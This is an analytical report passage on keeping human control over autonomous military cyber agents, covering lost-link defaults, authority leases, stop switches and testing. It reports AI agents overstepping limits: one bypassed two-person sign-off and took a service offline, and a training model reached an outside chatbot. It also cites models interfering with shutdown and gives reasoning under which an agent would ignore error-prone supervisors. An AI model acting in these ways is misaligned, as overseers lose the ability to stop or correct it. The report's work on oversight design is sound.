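An enemy may also be able to make headquarters more cautious. *Inducing and Mitigating a Self-Reinforcing Degradation in Decision-making Teams* (2016), which simulates how organisations make decisions, suggests that an adversary could push leaders into tight central control by publicising every error their field units make. After a few embarrassing mistakes by agents, headquarters might require approval for every action, and jamming would then disable the agents completely. The paper recommends orders that leave subordinates more freedom.

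But an agent with more freedom is easier to exploit in other ways. An enemy could cut the link and then show the agent false evidence while nobody is there to question it. The agent might then isolate healthy computers, helping the intruder. As the Blue-17 example suggests, an enemy able to garble a message might also turn defenders against each other. An enemy could also cut the link just before a ceasefire, let the agent violate it, and publicise the violation. Hvylya's *Petraeus reveals the real autonomous warfare problem hiding behind the drone hype* summarises a related warning that autonomous systems on both sides may respond to each other at machine speed.

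Commanders can't prevent jamming, but they can make it less useful. Losing contact should never give an agent new permissions, and it shouldn't immediately end the temporary measures that keep an intruder contained. The agent's default behavior also has to be acceptable even if the enemy knows it, because the enemy can probably work it out by jamming the link a few times and watching what happens.

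### How far reversibility settles the dispute

In defence, letting a cut-off agent continue with only reversible actions meets most of these demands. The agent can keep containing the intruder, so the enemy gains less from jamming it. It can't do anything permanent, so the enemy also gains less from deceiving it.

The supply truck is a hard case because the agent may have to delete malware permanently, and the driver may die if the agent waits. The commander could approve one narrow permanent action in advance, such as restoring the steering computer from a copy that engineers have checked. This permission should apply whether or not the link works, because otherwise an enemy could activate it by jamming the link.

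For Oktenli, the same sorting nearly settles what an agent may do in offence, because little of what it does to a foreign system is fully reversible. An agent that loses contact during an offensive operation could keep watching for a while and then withdraw, but it couldn't start an attack. A commander who needs an attack to go ahead during a blackout would have to authorise that specific attack beforehand, with a short expiry time and a check that the target hasn't changed.

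Reversibility also offers less protection the longer an interruption lasts, because the harm from an action keeps growing until someone undoes it. An outage of the scheduling server is a nuisance after ten minutes but could ground the base's aircraft after ten hours. A good default must therefore reduce the agent's authority over time, which requires deciding when contact counts as lost and how long each permission lasts.

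### How many missed signals to wait for

An agent that misses a heartbeat can't tell whether the link has failed or the signal is late. *Robust Failure Detection Architecture for Large Scale Distributed Systems* (Dobre, Pop and colleagues, 2009) explains that waiting longer before declaring a failure reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real failures. During that delay, a cut-off agent would go on acting without supervision.

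Suppose each signal has a chance p of getting lost, independently of the others. The average number of signals before k misses in a row is then:

(1 − pᵏ) / (pᵏ(1 − p))

This is a standard result about runs, and *Tools for the analysis of quantum protocols requiring state generation* (2023) gives the same formula for runs of successes. It is easier to calculate as the sum 1/p + 1/p² + … + 1/pᵏ. If headquarters sends one signal a minute and 5% go missing, three misses in a row take an average of 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 signals, or about 5.8 days. Waiting for a fourth miss adds 160,000 signals, so the agent would stop by mistake only about once every 117 days.

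If the agent takes 20 actions a minute, a rule of three misses allows roughly 60 unsupervised actions after a real loss of contact, and a rule of four allows roughly 80. The 20 extra actions seem worth accepting to make false stops 20 times less frequent.

It looks much worse when losses are not independent. Dobre and colleagues note that message losses tend to come in bursts. Bad weather can spoil several signals in a row, and a jammer blocks every signal for as long as it is on. *Recurrence algorithms of waiting time for the success run of length k* (Oh, Park and Kim, 2022) also covers the case in which each result depends on the one before. Suppose that 5% of signals still go missing on average, but that after one miss the next signal has a 50% chance of going missing too. Three misses in a row then occur about every 2.6 hours.

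| Misses in a row before contact counts as lost | Average time to a false stop, independent losses | Average time to a false stop, clustered losses | Unsupervised actions after a real loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 hours | 1.3 hours | About 40 |
| 3 | 5.8 days | 2.6 hours | About 60 |
| 4 | 117 days | 5.3 hours | About 80 |
| 9 | About a million years | 7.1 days | About 180 |

These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real link. With clustered losses, the agent has to wait for nine misses to get roughly the protection against false stops that three seemed to offer. Neither column covers deliberate jamming, because an enemy can cause three misses whenever it chooses by transmitting for about three minutes, and no value of p describes that.

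Engineers have designed cleverer rules than counting misses. Wang, Schiller and Chiasserini (2026), in *Which ◇P Algorithm is Suitable for You?*, compared 13 failure detectors, programs that judge from a machine's signals whether it is still working. They tested most of them on 24-hour recordings of real network traffic and ran the others live. No detector was best under all conditions, so a force would have to test the candidates on its own links. The trials varied the signal rate, the load on the machines and the pattern of crashes, but didn't include an enemy who jams or forges signals.

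Some of the detectors that Wang and colleagues tested output a rising level of suspicion instead of a yes or no, and each application sets its own threshold. This would suit an agent because it could use different thresholds for different actions. It could postpone a deletion after a single missed signal, since a false alarm would cause only a short delay, and wait for many more misses before doing anything disruptive.

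### How long a permission should last

Heartbeats can keep arriving for a week while nobody is monitoring the agent, so they don't show that anyone still wants it to continue. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* asks designers to consider whether the person who delegated authority can still redirect or revoke it at the moment of action, and warns against treating this as an edge case. An authority lease addresses this problem.

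The right length depends on how quickly orders go out of date and how much harm an outdated one would do. Let q₀ be the chance that the order is right when a person last confirms it. After t hours that chance has fallen to q₀e^(−λt), where λ measures how fast events overtake orders. Acting brings a benefit B if the order is still right and a harm H if it is wrong. On average, acting is worthwhile as long as the chance of being right is above H/(B + H). The chance falls to that level, and the authority should end, at:

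t = (1/λ) · ln(q₀(B + H)/H)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm. For example, suppose q₀ = 0.95, B = 10 and λ = 0.1 per hour. At that rate, the chance halves about every seven hours.

| Harm if wrong (H) | Lowest acceptable chance of being right | Length of the lease |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 23.5 hours |
| 10 | 50% | 6.4 hours |
| 100 | 91% | 26 minutes |
| 190 or more | 95% or more | None |

The last row shows which actions an agent should never take without current approval. If the harm is at least 19 times the benefit, the agent shouldn't act on an earlier order, even one that was 95% likely to be right when a person confirmed it.

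Nobody will know these values precisely, but only the ratio of benefit to harm matters, which makes estimating a little easier. For mild actions, small errors don't change the lease length much. If q₀ is 0.90 instead of 0.95, the longest lease in the table shrinks by only about half an hour. But the 26-minute lease disappears, so a commander who is slightly too confident about a dangerous order could grant authority the agent shouldn't have.

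The formula also assumes that orders go out of date at a steady rate, but a ceasefire can make one wrong immediately. Doubling λ halves the length of every lease, and planners should choose a value suited to a crisis because links tend to fail when events are moving fastest.

The order's time limit should run from when a person last confirmed the order, not from when the agent notices that it has lost contact. Automatic renewals should not count, because a program can keep sending them long after the responsible officer has left.

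### Agents that must stay silent

Heartbeat signals don't work for an agent under radio silence, because its operators learn nothing from a missing signal and the agent can't ask for more time without risking discovery.

A silent agent therefore needs a fixed lease, whose end the commander sets before the operation begins. The lease must cover the planned silence, so the commander can include only actions that would still be acceptable on the lease's last day. With the illustrative values of q₀ and λ, an action under a three-day lease would need a benefit about 1,400 times its possible harm. Few actions other than watching would qualify, unless the situation is unusually stable. The US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE agents would also need a fixed lease.

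If the agent can listen without transmitting, headquarters could renew the lease with a signed broadcast at agreed times. But headquarters would be renewing it without any report from the agent, which might already have attacked the wrong machine, so broadcasts are safer for shortening a lease than for extending one. If the enemy blocks them, the original end date still applies.

When a fixed lease runs out in a foreign network, the agent should follow a withdrawal route that its planners rehearsed. If it can't do so safely, it should stop acting and wait. It shouldn't be able to extend its own lease on the grounds that it has nearly finished.

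### A default for the remote base

The base commander can combine the two methods by giving the agent one clock for missed signals and another for human renewals. The values below come from the earlier illustrations. "May take alone" refers to the actions in the delegation table, with the same limits on numbers and duration.

| What has happened | What changes |
|---|---|
| One missed signal | The agent postpones deletions and restores from backup, even if it already has approval |
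| Three missed signals | The agent finishes or reverses its current step, then takes only actions it may take alone |
| Nine missed signals | An alarm on the base wakes the administrator on call |
| No human renewal for six hours | The agent isolates no more servers and suspends no more accounts |
| No human renewal for 23 hours | The agent takes no new containment measures, and only watches, copies logs and warns people |

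With clustered losses, the agent would reach three misses by mistake several times a day. That is tolerable because the agent would only be unable to carry out approved actions until the next signal arrives. Waking an administrator every three hours would be too often, so the alarm sounds only after nine misses.

The duty officer at headquarters should renew the lease every four hours, well before the six-hour limit. If the link fails just before a renewal is due, the agent can still isolate servers for about two hours, so a brief fault won't end its authority to do so.

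On the night of the intrusion, the link drops before headquarters answers the agent's request to isolate the scheduling server. After three minutes, the agent stops waiting for an answer. It keeps its temporary measures against the intruder in place and leaves the server connected. After nine minutes, the alarm goes off. If the commander has put a trained administrator on call, that person can see the actual situation and decide whether to isolate the server.

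The commander could also decide about the server each evening. On a night without flights, isolating it by mistake would do little harm, so the commander might sign an extra permission for the agent to isolate it on its own. If the harm and benefit are about equal, the illustrative lease is a little over six hours. If a medical flight is due and the harm is ten times greater, the lease falls to 26 minutes, which is too short to be practical, and the commander should withhold the permission. The commander's decision applies whether or not the link works, so the enemy can't change it by jamming.

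An intruder might still reach the server on a night when the agent is not permitted to isolate it, and the agent would have to let that happen. The leases would also expire if an enemy jammed the link for a whole day. The commander has at most 23 hours from the last renewal to restore the link or get someone to the base who can defend the network without the agent.

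## Keeping a human override that works

A lease eventually ends a mistaken agent's authority, but a person who notices the mistake needs an override so they don't have to wait hours for the lease to expire. A plan can include an override for years before anyone discovers that it doesn't work.

### What an override needs

A stop order must reach the agent, or the program that carries out the agent's actions, and the receiving machine must be able to verify that the order is genuine. The order must take effect on every copy of the agent in time to prevent the damage. A named person must be responsible for giving it, with a named successor if that person can't be found. Whoever gives the order must understand what the agent is doing well enough to decide whether to stop it.

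| Requirement | One way it fails | How people would notice |
|---|---|---|
| A path to the agent | The stop order uses the same satellite link as everything else, and the link is down | A harmless test order gets no receipt |
| Proof that the order is genuine | A certificate on the base has expired, so the base rejects a real order | The test order comes back rejected |
| Enough time | The agent finishes before anyone reads the alert | A timed drill takes longer than the damage would |
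| Effect on every copy | A helper on another server never gets the order | The number of running copies doesn't match the list |
| A named person and successor | Two officers each assume the other will act | Nobody answers an unannounced call at three in the morning |
| Understanding | The supervisor approves whatever the agent proposes | The supervisor approves a bad proposal that someone planted |

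The test orders resemble a proposal in *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) to regularly send agents small, harmless corrections that they can't tell apart from routine commands. The receipt should come from the program that enforces the stop, because an agent can acknowledge an order to stop and keep running.

A safeguard can also exist but not apply to the agent. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines 695 public incidents. In one, Amazon's Kiro agent was supposed to fix a bug. It inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the rule that two people must sign off on changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The study concludes that what people can see, stop and undo depends critically on the agent's setup, as well as on the model.

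### How much an agent does before it stops

An agent that goes wrong keeps acting until the stop takes effect. The number of actions it takes in that time is:

actions = rate × (detection + human decision + transmission + shutdown)

OpenAI has published realistic values for some of these. *Control Room* describes a system, announced in November 2026, that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Each research job has an identification number, and the software running the model checks that number with Control Room before producing anything. Once someone cancels the number, the software refuses further requests. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) attributes the delay to a cache that the company uses to handle the volume of checks.

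CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only when the stop order arrives. In August, OpenAI set targets for the earlier stages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. Staff then have another 30 minutes to dismiss a serious alert or pause the activity.

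A case from September shows how human override can go wrong. An OpenAI model in training found a way to reach an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours after the alert. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI admitting to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

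No public source gives the action rate of a military cyber agent, so the table uses the rate assumed earlier for the base, 20 actions a minute. Transmission time inside a data centre is short enough to ignore.

| Case | Detection | Human decision | Shutdown | Actions before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's targets, used in full | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 35 seconds | About 1,210 |
| The September run | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours | By hand, within the 2.5 hours | About 3,300 |
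| The September run, if the reviewer had used Control Room at once | 15 minutes | 3 minutes | 35 seconds | About 370 |

In the first row, the 35 seconds account for about 12 of the 1,210 actions. OpenAI wants to reduce that delay to zero, which would help with an agent that makes several requests a second, but people take far longer to notice a problem and decide what to do. Detection can also take much longer than 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that monitoring is harder when a model's written reasoning omits its intention to cheat.

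The 35-second figure also applies only inside OpenAI's own research data centres, where the company controls the machines and the network. Over a degraded satellite link, transmission alone could take minutes. And cutting off a model doesn't end a command it has already started. CIOL notes that the research job may keep running without its model, so a script that was deleting files could keep deleting them.

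For each action the agent may take, planners should compare the total delay with the time the agent needs to do lasting harm. If an agent can erase a disk in ten seconds and people need 20 minutes to stop it, the override gives no protection against erasing disks. The agent should either need approval before erasing a disk or be unable to erase one. On the base, an agent that went wrong for an hour could send about 1,200 requests, but the program enforcing its delegation would let it isolate only two servers at a time.

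### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system could halt an engagement or abort a missile in flight. Patriots still shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that in semi-automatic mode the Patriot missile system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, says its designers took the logic for automatic mode from Safeguard, a defence against nuclear missiles. Commanders in a nuclear war would have accepted far more risk of hitting the wrong target.

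The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over Iraq. If the missile-defense system had mistaken one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced about 41 false targets against nine real ones. Defenders of a computer network face the same problem because almost all activity on it is harmless.

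The first aircraft was a British Tornado, which a battery in northern Kuwait shot down on 23 March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Commanders then apparently wanted a second check before each engagement. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone made it ready again.

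This improvised override led to the second shootdown. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired and destroyed a US Navy F-18. The officer either didn't know what mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

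An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer hadn't aborted the missile after launch. Hawley considers this unfair and thinks the board relied on hindsight. He writes that in both cases the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and that some batteries had only a weak connection to their battalion headquarters. It recommended giving operators more control.

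The F-18 case shows the risk of lifting a pause, which released all the machine's pending actions. A cyber agent might have a dozen approved requests in its queue when someone pauses it, and some will be out of date by the time someone resumes it. The resume control should clear the queue, and its label should state exactly what will happen next.

### How supervisors lose touch

Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* attributes part of the Patriot failures to automation bias, which it defines as unwarranted over-reliance on automation. People with this bias watch the system less closely and accept its judgement without checking it.

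In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitored a simulated aircraft with or without a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, people using it missed the event more often than people without it. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when reliable instruments contradicted it.

Wang and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that the better a system performs, the less prepared its supervisor is to take over. After the shootdowns, an Army general asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Someone watching a cyber agent that has made no mistakes for three months would have similar difficulty staying vigilant.

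*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), published by the National Defense University, describes the decline in human control in five levels. At the first level, the AI gathers data and a person decides. At the second, the AI also ranks the options, which begins to shape what the person considers. At the third, it carries out tasks while a person supervises, often passively. At the fourth, it chooses and acts within a set mission, and people defer to it because it seems reliable. At the fifth, people have set the limits in advance but don't use their own judgement when the AI acts.

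Annett and Giordano argue that the danger comes more from weaker human engagement than from autonomy itself. They want mandatory human checkpoints when a situation escalates, and regular reviews that supervisors can't skip. They offer no data, but the Patriot cases fit their third and fourth levels well. But their definition of meaningful involvement is too broad. It lets people exercise their authority either when a decision is made or earlier, through design, so a military could satisfy it with a carefully designed agent that no one can stop.

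Training alone isn't enough, because the system's design may limit what an operator can do. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode was almost all-or-nothing, with few points at which a crew could influence an engagement. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues more broadly that the way militaries buy and design software contributes to accidents. One of its cases is the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS John S. McCain and a tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the navigation software.

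### A score for the quality of control

Sahoo wants commanders to measure how much control they have from minute to minute, instead of assuming that they either have it or don't. His paper lists six ways of losing it:

- An agent misinterprets an order. Told to leave the scheduling server alone, it might still block all the traffic to it.
- It accepts a correction but adjusts its plan so that little changes.
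- It trusts its own evidence over the operator's.
- It takes many small, permitted steps that add up to something irreversible.
- The operator's picture of the agent goes out of date, so the operator's corrections no longer make sense.
- One agent's odd behaviour makes other agents defensive, which makes them look odd too, until nobody can direct the group.

Sahoo scores each of these from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six, because an operator who has lost control in one way can't make up for it in another. Above 0.8, the agent works normally. Below 0.6, it may take only reversible actions, and below 0.2 it takes no autonomous actions and falls back on a predefined safe behaviour. Software outside the agent enforces these restrictions.

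In an invented scenario, eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing while an enemy feeds them false sensor data. The commander tells them to ignore a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere. The lowest of the six scores falls to 0.58, which restricts the whole group to reversible actions. The average score of 0.78 would have hidden the problem.

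Nobody has tested the score in a real operation, and the scenario shows how much it depends on calibration. Sahoo divides the change in the drone's behaviour by the change the commander wanted. Sahoo uses this ratio unadjusted at the start of the mission and again after the commander has reset the drone's mistaken beliefs, but at the critical moment divides the ratio of 0.4 by a target of 0.6, which gives 0.67. Without that adjustment, the overall score would have been 0.40, on the edge of a much stricter level. The score for remaining irreversible actions also recovers by the end, though nobody in the scenario adds to the budget.

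The score would cause trouble for an agent that loses its link, because one of the score's six parts measures how recently the agent and its operator exchanged information and falls to zero if the silence lasts long enough. An enemy could therefore stop the agent just by jamming the link. Sahoo calls such attacks "denial-of-governance" and suggests varying the thresholds randomly and keeping them secret. That might slow an enemy, but it would also make the agent less predictable to its own side.

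The six measures are more useful as a checklist on the supervisor's screen than as a single score. The second is especially valuable because an operator can send a small correction and see how much the agent's behaviour changes. Because the single score is untested, a commander would for now do better to look at each measure separately when deciding what the agent may do.

### When a person should take over

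Supervisors can't watch everything, so they need to know when it is worth stepping in. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, treat this as a problem of clustered errors. An agent that misreads a file may act on the mistake and then misunderstand the result, so one error makes another more likely. A simplified version of their formula for the error rate at time t is:

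rate = μ + Σ a·e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the usual error rate, tᵢ is the time of each past error, a is how much an error adds to the rate, and β is how quickly that effect fades. Suppose an agent usually makes 0.1 errors an hour, and each error adds 0.5 to the rate, with the increase halving every hour. Three errors in quick succession push the rate to 1.6 an hour. After three hours without another error, it falls to about 0.29. A person should therefore take over after a cluster of errors and return control after a quiet period.

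Yan and colleagues first checked whether past errors help predict later ones, and found that they did in two sets of records. One set came from coding agents and had 52 errors in the 78 sessions used for testing. The other had 270 failures in 9,017 decisions. The analysis was exploratory, and the error labels in the coding-agent set were provisional.

They then trained a program, in a simulation, to decide when a human should take over. It did better than leaving either the agent or the human permanently in charge, when staff time, errors and handovers were counted against each option. When past errors had half their normal effect on later ones, an agent that started in control almost always kept it, and humans held control 0.9% of the time. At one and a half times the normal effect, humans held control 74% of the time.

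The result also depended heavily on the fixed cost of human control. Raising it from 75% to 125% of its normal value cut the humans' share from 76% to 14%. A short-staffed commander could use a model like this to justify almost no supervision, so the cost assigned to a serious error deserves at least as much scrutiny as the cost of staff.

The model assumes that supervisors see errors promptly, that checking makes errors less frequent, and that a cluster of errors doesn't make each one more severe. It also excludes emergency stops. The program sets how urgently to switch, and the switch then happens at a random time. With an average wait of ten minutes, there is a 37% chance that nobody has taken over after ten minutes.

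Lost contact breaks the first assumption. A supervisor who receives no reports sees no errors, so a naive version of the model would count the silence as a period without errors and recommend giving the agent more freedom. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that delayed detection can let errors accumulate and may make sustained supervision more valuable. Unobserved time shouldn't count towards an agent's good record.

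### Whether an agent will accept interruption

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) examines when an agent would have a reason to let people stop it. It models a robot that can act, switch itself off, or propose an action and let a human decide. The robot's goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, but it is uncertain what they are.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance of having a value of −20. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human can tell which case it is and blocks the harmful one, asking first is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, so the robot does best by leaving the human in control of the off switch.

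This reasoning fails if the robot is certain, because it then has nothing to learn from asking. The reasoning also weakens if the human makes mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, asking is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot does better to ignore a human who is wrong more than a third of the time. A cyber agent that considered its supervisors slow or badly informed might likewise conclude that it should ignore them.

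In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong examined how interruptions can bias what an agent learns. In their example, a robot earns rewards by sorting boxes indoors or fetching them from outside. People keep interrupting it outside when it rains, so it may learn to stay indoors. They showed that some learning methods already avoid this bias and others can avoid it with a small change. In both cases, the agent learns as if the interruptions would never happen again.

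Neither result guarantees anything about an agent built on a language model, which may not have a single clear goal and usually doesn't learn from rewards while it works. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that, in its tests, some language models had interfered with attempts to shut them down.

A stop that doesn't need the agent's cooperation, like the one Control Room uses, is safer. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate supervising layer on simulated robots. When conditions changed during a task, robots without the layer always continued unsafely, while robots with it did so 22% of the time. The layer caught only about 61% of violations as they happened, so a stop outside the model still depends on someone or something noticing the problem.

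### Who should hold the stop control

The local commander knows which services matter at the time and answers for the agent's actions, but may be asleep or too committed to the mission to stop the agent. Higher headquarters knows about other operations and may be first to hear of a ceasefire, but it needs a working link to intervene. The vendor may understand the model better than either of them, but it knows the least about the battle. In the United States, NSPM-11 also bars suppliers from disabling AI systems that troops depend on.

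If several people share the control, the designers must decide how many of them have to agree to use it. Suppose there are three holders, each with an 80% chance of being reachable when needed and a 1% chance that an enemy has stolen their credentials.

| Who must order the stop | Chance that enough holders are reachable | Chance that an enemy could forge the order |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 99.2% | 3.0% |
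| Any two | 89.6% | 0.03% |
| All three | 51.2% | 0.0001% |

These numbers are valid only if the holders fail independently. If two of them use the same satellite link, jamming it cuts off both at once, so at least one holder should be on site.

A forged stop order is a serious threat to a defensive agent, because an intruder may want the agent stopped. Each order should carry a digital signature, name the agent it applies to, and include an expiry time and a number that works only once, so that an intruder can't resend an old one. A message that fails the check shouldn't stop the agent, but it should alert a person, in case it is a genuine order that was garbled.

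Planners can also make a false stop less harmful by using a pause that blocks new actions but leaves existing containment in place. An intruder gains less from this pause than from a full shutdown. Any one holder should be able to order it, since speed matters and a mistaken pause does limited harm. Removing the containment, deleting the agent or letting it resume should require two people.

Raj reports that Control Room blocks all model output if it fails. This is sensible in research, where the result is some lost work. The base shouldn't copy it, because an intruder could then switch off the defence by crashing the stop service. If the stop service fails, the agent should keep to the actions it may take alone when out of contact, and an alarm should call the administrator.

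### Whether a nominal override is worse than none

A commander who trusts a stop button may give the agent wider powers, put fewer people on duty and skip other safeguards. If the button doesn't work, the agent is then more dangerous than if the commander had known there was no button. A faulty button also leaves someone to take the blame, as happened to the officer in the F-18 case.

Even a slow or unreliable override can still stop a mistake that develops over days. OpenAI's staff ended the run in September, though it took them two and a half hours. Removing a weak override would make sense only if people couldn't stop relying on it.

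Both views are partly right, and which one applies depends on how much authority the commander delegated because there was an override. The commander could ask whether they would sign the same delegation if they knew the override didn't work. If they would, a poor override can only help. If they wouldn't, they need recent evidence that the override works, and the delegation should be no wider than that evidence supports.

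### An override for the remote base

The base already has a separate program that holds the credentials and checks the agent's requests. The commander can add a physical switch that makes this program refuse every new request. The agent and its helpers can act only through the program, so one switch covers them all. It works without the satellite link, and even if the agent does not follow a command to stop. Servers that the agent has already isolated stay isolated until their time limits expire.

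The administrator on call is the obvious person to use the switch, with a named deputy, but at night both may be asleep. The base probably has somebody awake, such as a watchkeeper who answers the phones. With assumed times and 20 requests a minute, the difference is large:

| Who stops the agent | Detection | Human decision | Transmission and shutdown | Requests before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
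| Duty officer at headquarters, with a working link | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 seconds | About 145 |
| Administrator on call, including time to wake up and reach the switch | 2 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 seconds | About 340 |
| Watchkeeper on the base | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 5 seconds | About 60 |

The watchkeeper doesn't know enough to direct the agent, but pausing it requires much less understanding. A short card could list the reasons to turn the switch, such as the clinic losing its network or the agent reaching its limit on isolated laptops. Turning the switch would also wake the administrator, who would check the list of the agent's actions before reading its explanation. Only the administrator and the commander together could let the agent resume, and it would start with an empty queue.

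Suppose the link is down on the night of the intrusion, and forged log entries lead the agent to isolate healthy laptops. When it isolates the fifth, an alarm sounds and the watchkeeper turns the switch to pause the agent. The intruder then has about 15 minutes when nobody adds new defences. The commander should accept that risk in writing when appointing the watchkeeper, because a watchkeeper who expects a reprimand for a mistaken pause will probably wait for the administrator.

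## Testing the arrangement and taking back control after contact returns

The base commander now has a draft delegation, a default for lost contact and a stop switch, but nobody has tested them together. The program that enforces the limits might block the wrong requests, and the watchkeeper might not find the switch in the dark. Testers should run the whole arrangement, including the people, on a copy of the base's network before the commander signs the delegation.

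The test network has to closely copy the base's own, because passing a test on a generic laboratory network is little evidence of how an agent will behave on this base. Dotterrer and colleagues note that defensive agents trained by trial and error struggle on unfamiliar networks. They also recall a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which automated hacking systems did well under the contest's rules but could not cope with more varied software and networks.

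The copy also has to be sealed, and after the testing incidents of 2026, someone outside the test team should check that it is. When agents in AISI's July test reached real people, security monitoring detected a test system connecting through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Staff ended the runs and quarantined the machines within about an hour of the alert, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Testers therefore need a way to stop the exercise without relying on the stop control they are testing.

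### Breaking contact on purpose

| Test | What testers do | What the base's agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the link | Disconnect it at random moments, including halfway through a firewall change, and sometimes in one direction only | Finish or reverse its current step, then take only actions it may take alone |
| Degrade the link | Delay messages, lose them in clusters and deliver them out of order | Ignore approvals more than 15 minutes old |
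| Forge orders | Send orders with bad signatures, copies of old orders, and properly signed orders that exceed the sender's authority | Obey none of them, and alert a person |
| Remove the operator | Keep the link working but answer nothing | Treat silence as a refusal, and lose authority as the lease runs down |
| Change the situation | With the link down, announce a ceasefire or move medical records onto a server the agent may isolate | Check the target again before acting, and leave it alone if the facts have changed |

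Testers should combine these problems, as an enemy would. For example, they could cut the link, wait until the administrator is asleep, then restore the link and send a forged order.

Changing the situation is probably the hardest test. An agent can pass the others by following its rules mechanically, but here it has to notice that a rule no longer suits the facts. Some changes leave traces the agent could find, such as medical files on the server, but a ceasefire agreed elsewhere may leave none. No agent can pass the test without such traces, but testers can still measure how much harm the agent does before its lease runs out.

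They should record four other things in every trial.

Time to halt is the time between the stop order and the agent's last effect on the network, including the effects of commands already under way. Planners should use the slowest time they have seen, since an average can look acceptable even when one stop came too late.

Tests should count both the forbidden actions the agent requests and those the enforcing program allows. If the program refuses a forbidden request, the agent has a fault but the arrangement worked. If the action goes through, the program has a fault as well.

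Testers should count copies of the agent by checking what is running on every machine, rather than by asking the agent. Every copy should be accounted for.

A false stop happens when the agent stops while the link is usable. Testers need to count false stops because an agent that never does anything would score perfectly on the other three measures. For the same reason, they should run a practice intruder in each trial and record how far it gets.

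### What clean results prove

Suppose the agent gets through n independent trials without a violation. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the record can't rule out with 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a violation, the rate could still be as high as 1%. If the agent meets 200 similar situations in a deployment, a 1% rate would mean two violations on average and an 87% chance of at least one.

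| Trials | Violations found | Highest rate still plausible | Violations in 200 situations at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | About 10% | 20 |
| 300 | 0 | 1% | 2 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.2 |

The true rate may be far lower than these limits, or zero. But a commander who would not accept two violations needs either more than 300 trials or restrictions that make each violation harmless.

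If testers time 59 uses of the stop control, they can be 95% confident that the slowest stop took longer than at least 95% of all stops would under the same conditions.

Trials are rarely independent, though. Testers might write ten scenarios and run each one 30 times. If every run of a scenario had the same result, the 300 trials would be worth only ten, and the upper limit on the failure rate after no failures would be about 26%. With a correlation of only 0.1 between runs of the same scenario, the usual correction divides 300 by 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9. That leaves the equivalent of 77 independent trials, and the limit rises from 1% to almost 4%. Testers therefore learn more from writing new scenarios than from repeating old ones.

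The rule also assumes that the deployment resembles the trials, and an enemy will try to make it differ. An agent might fail in only one situation in a thousand but fail there every time, and an intruder who finds that situation can keep recreating it. A low failure rate in testing is therefore much better evidence about accidental failures than about failures an attacker causes deliberately.

### Models that suspect a test

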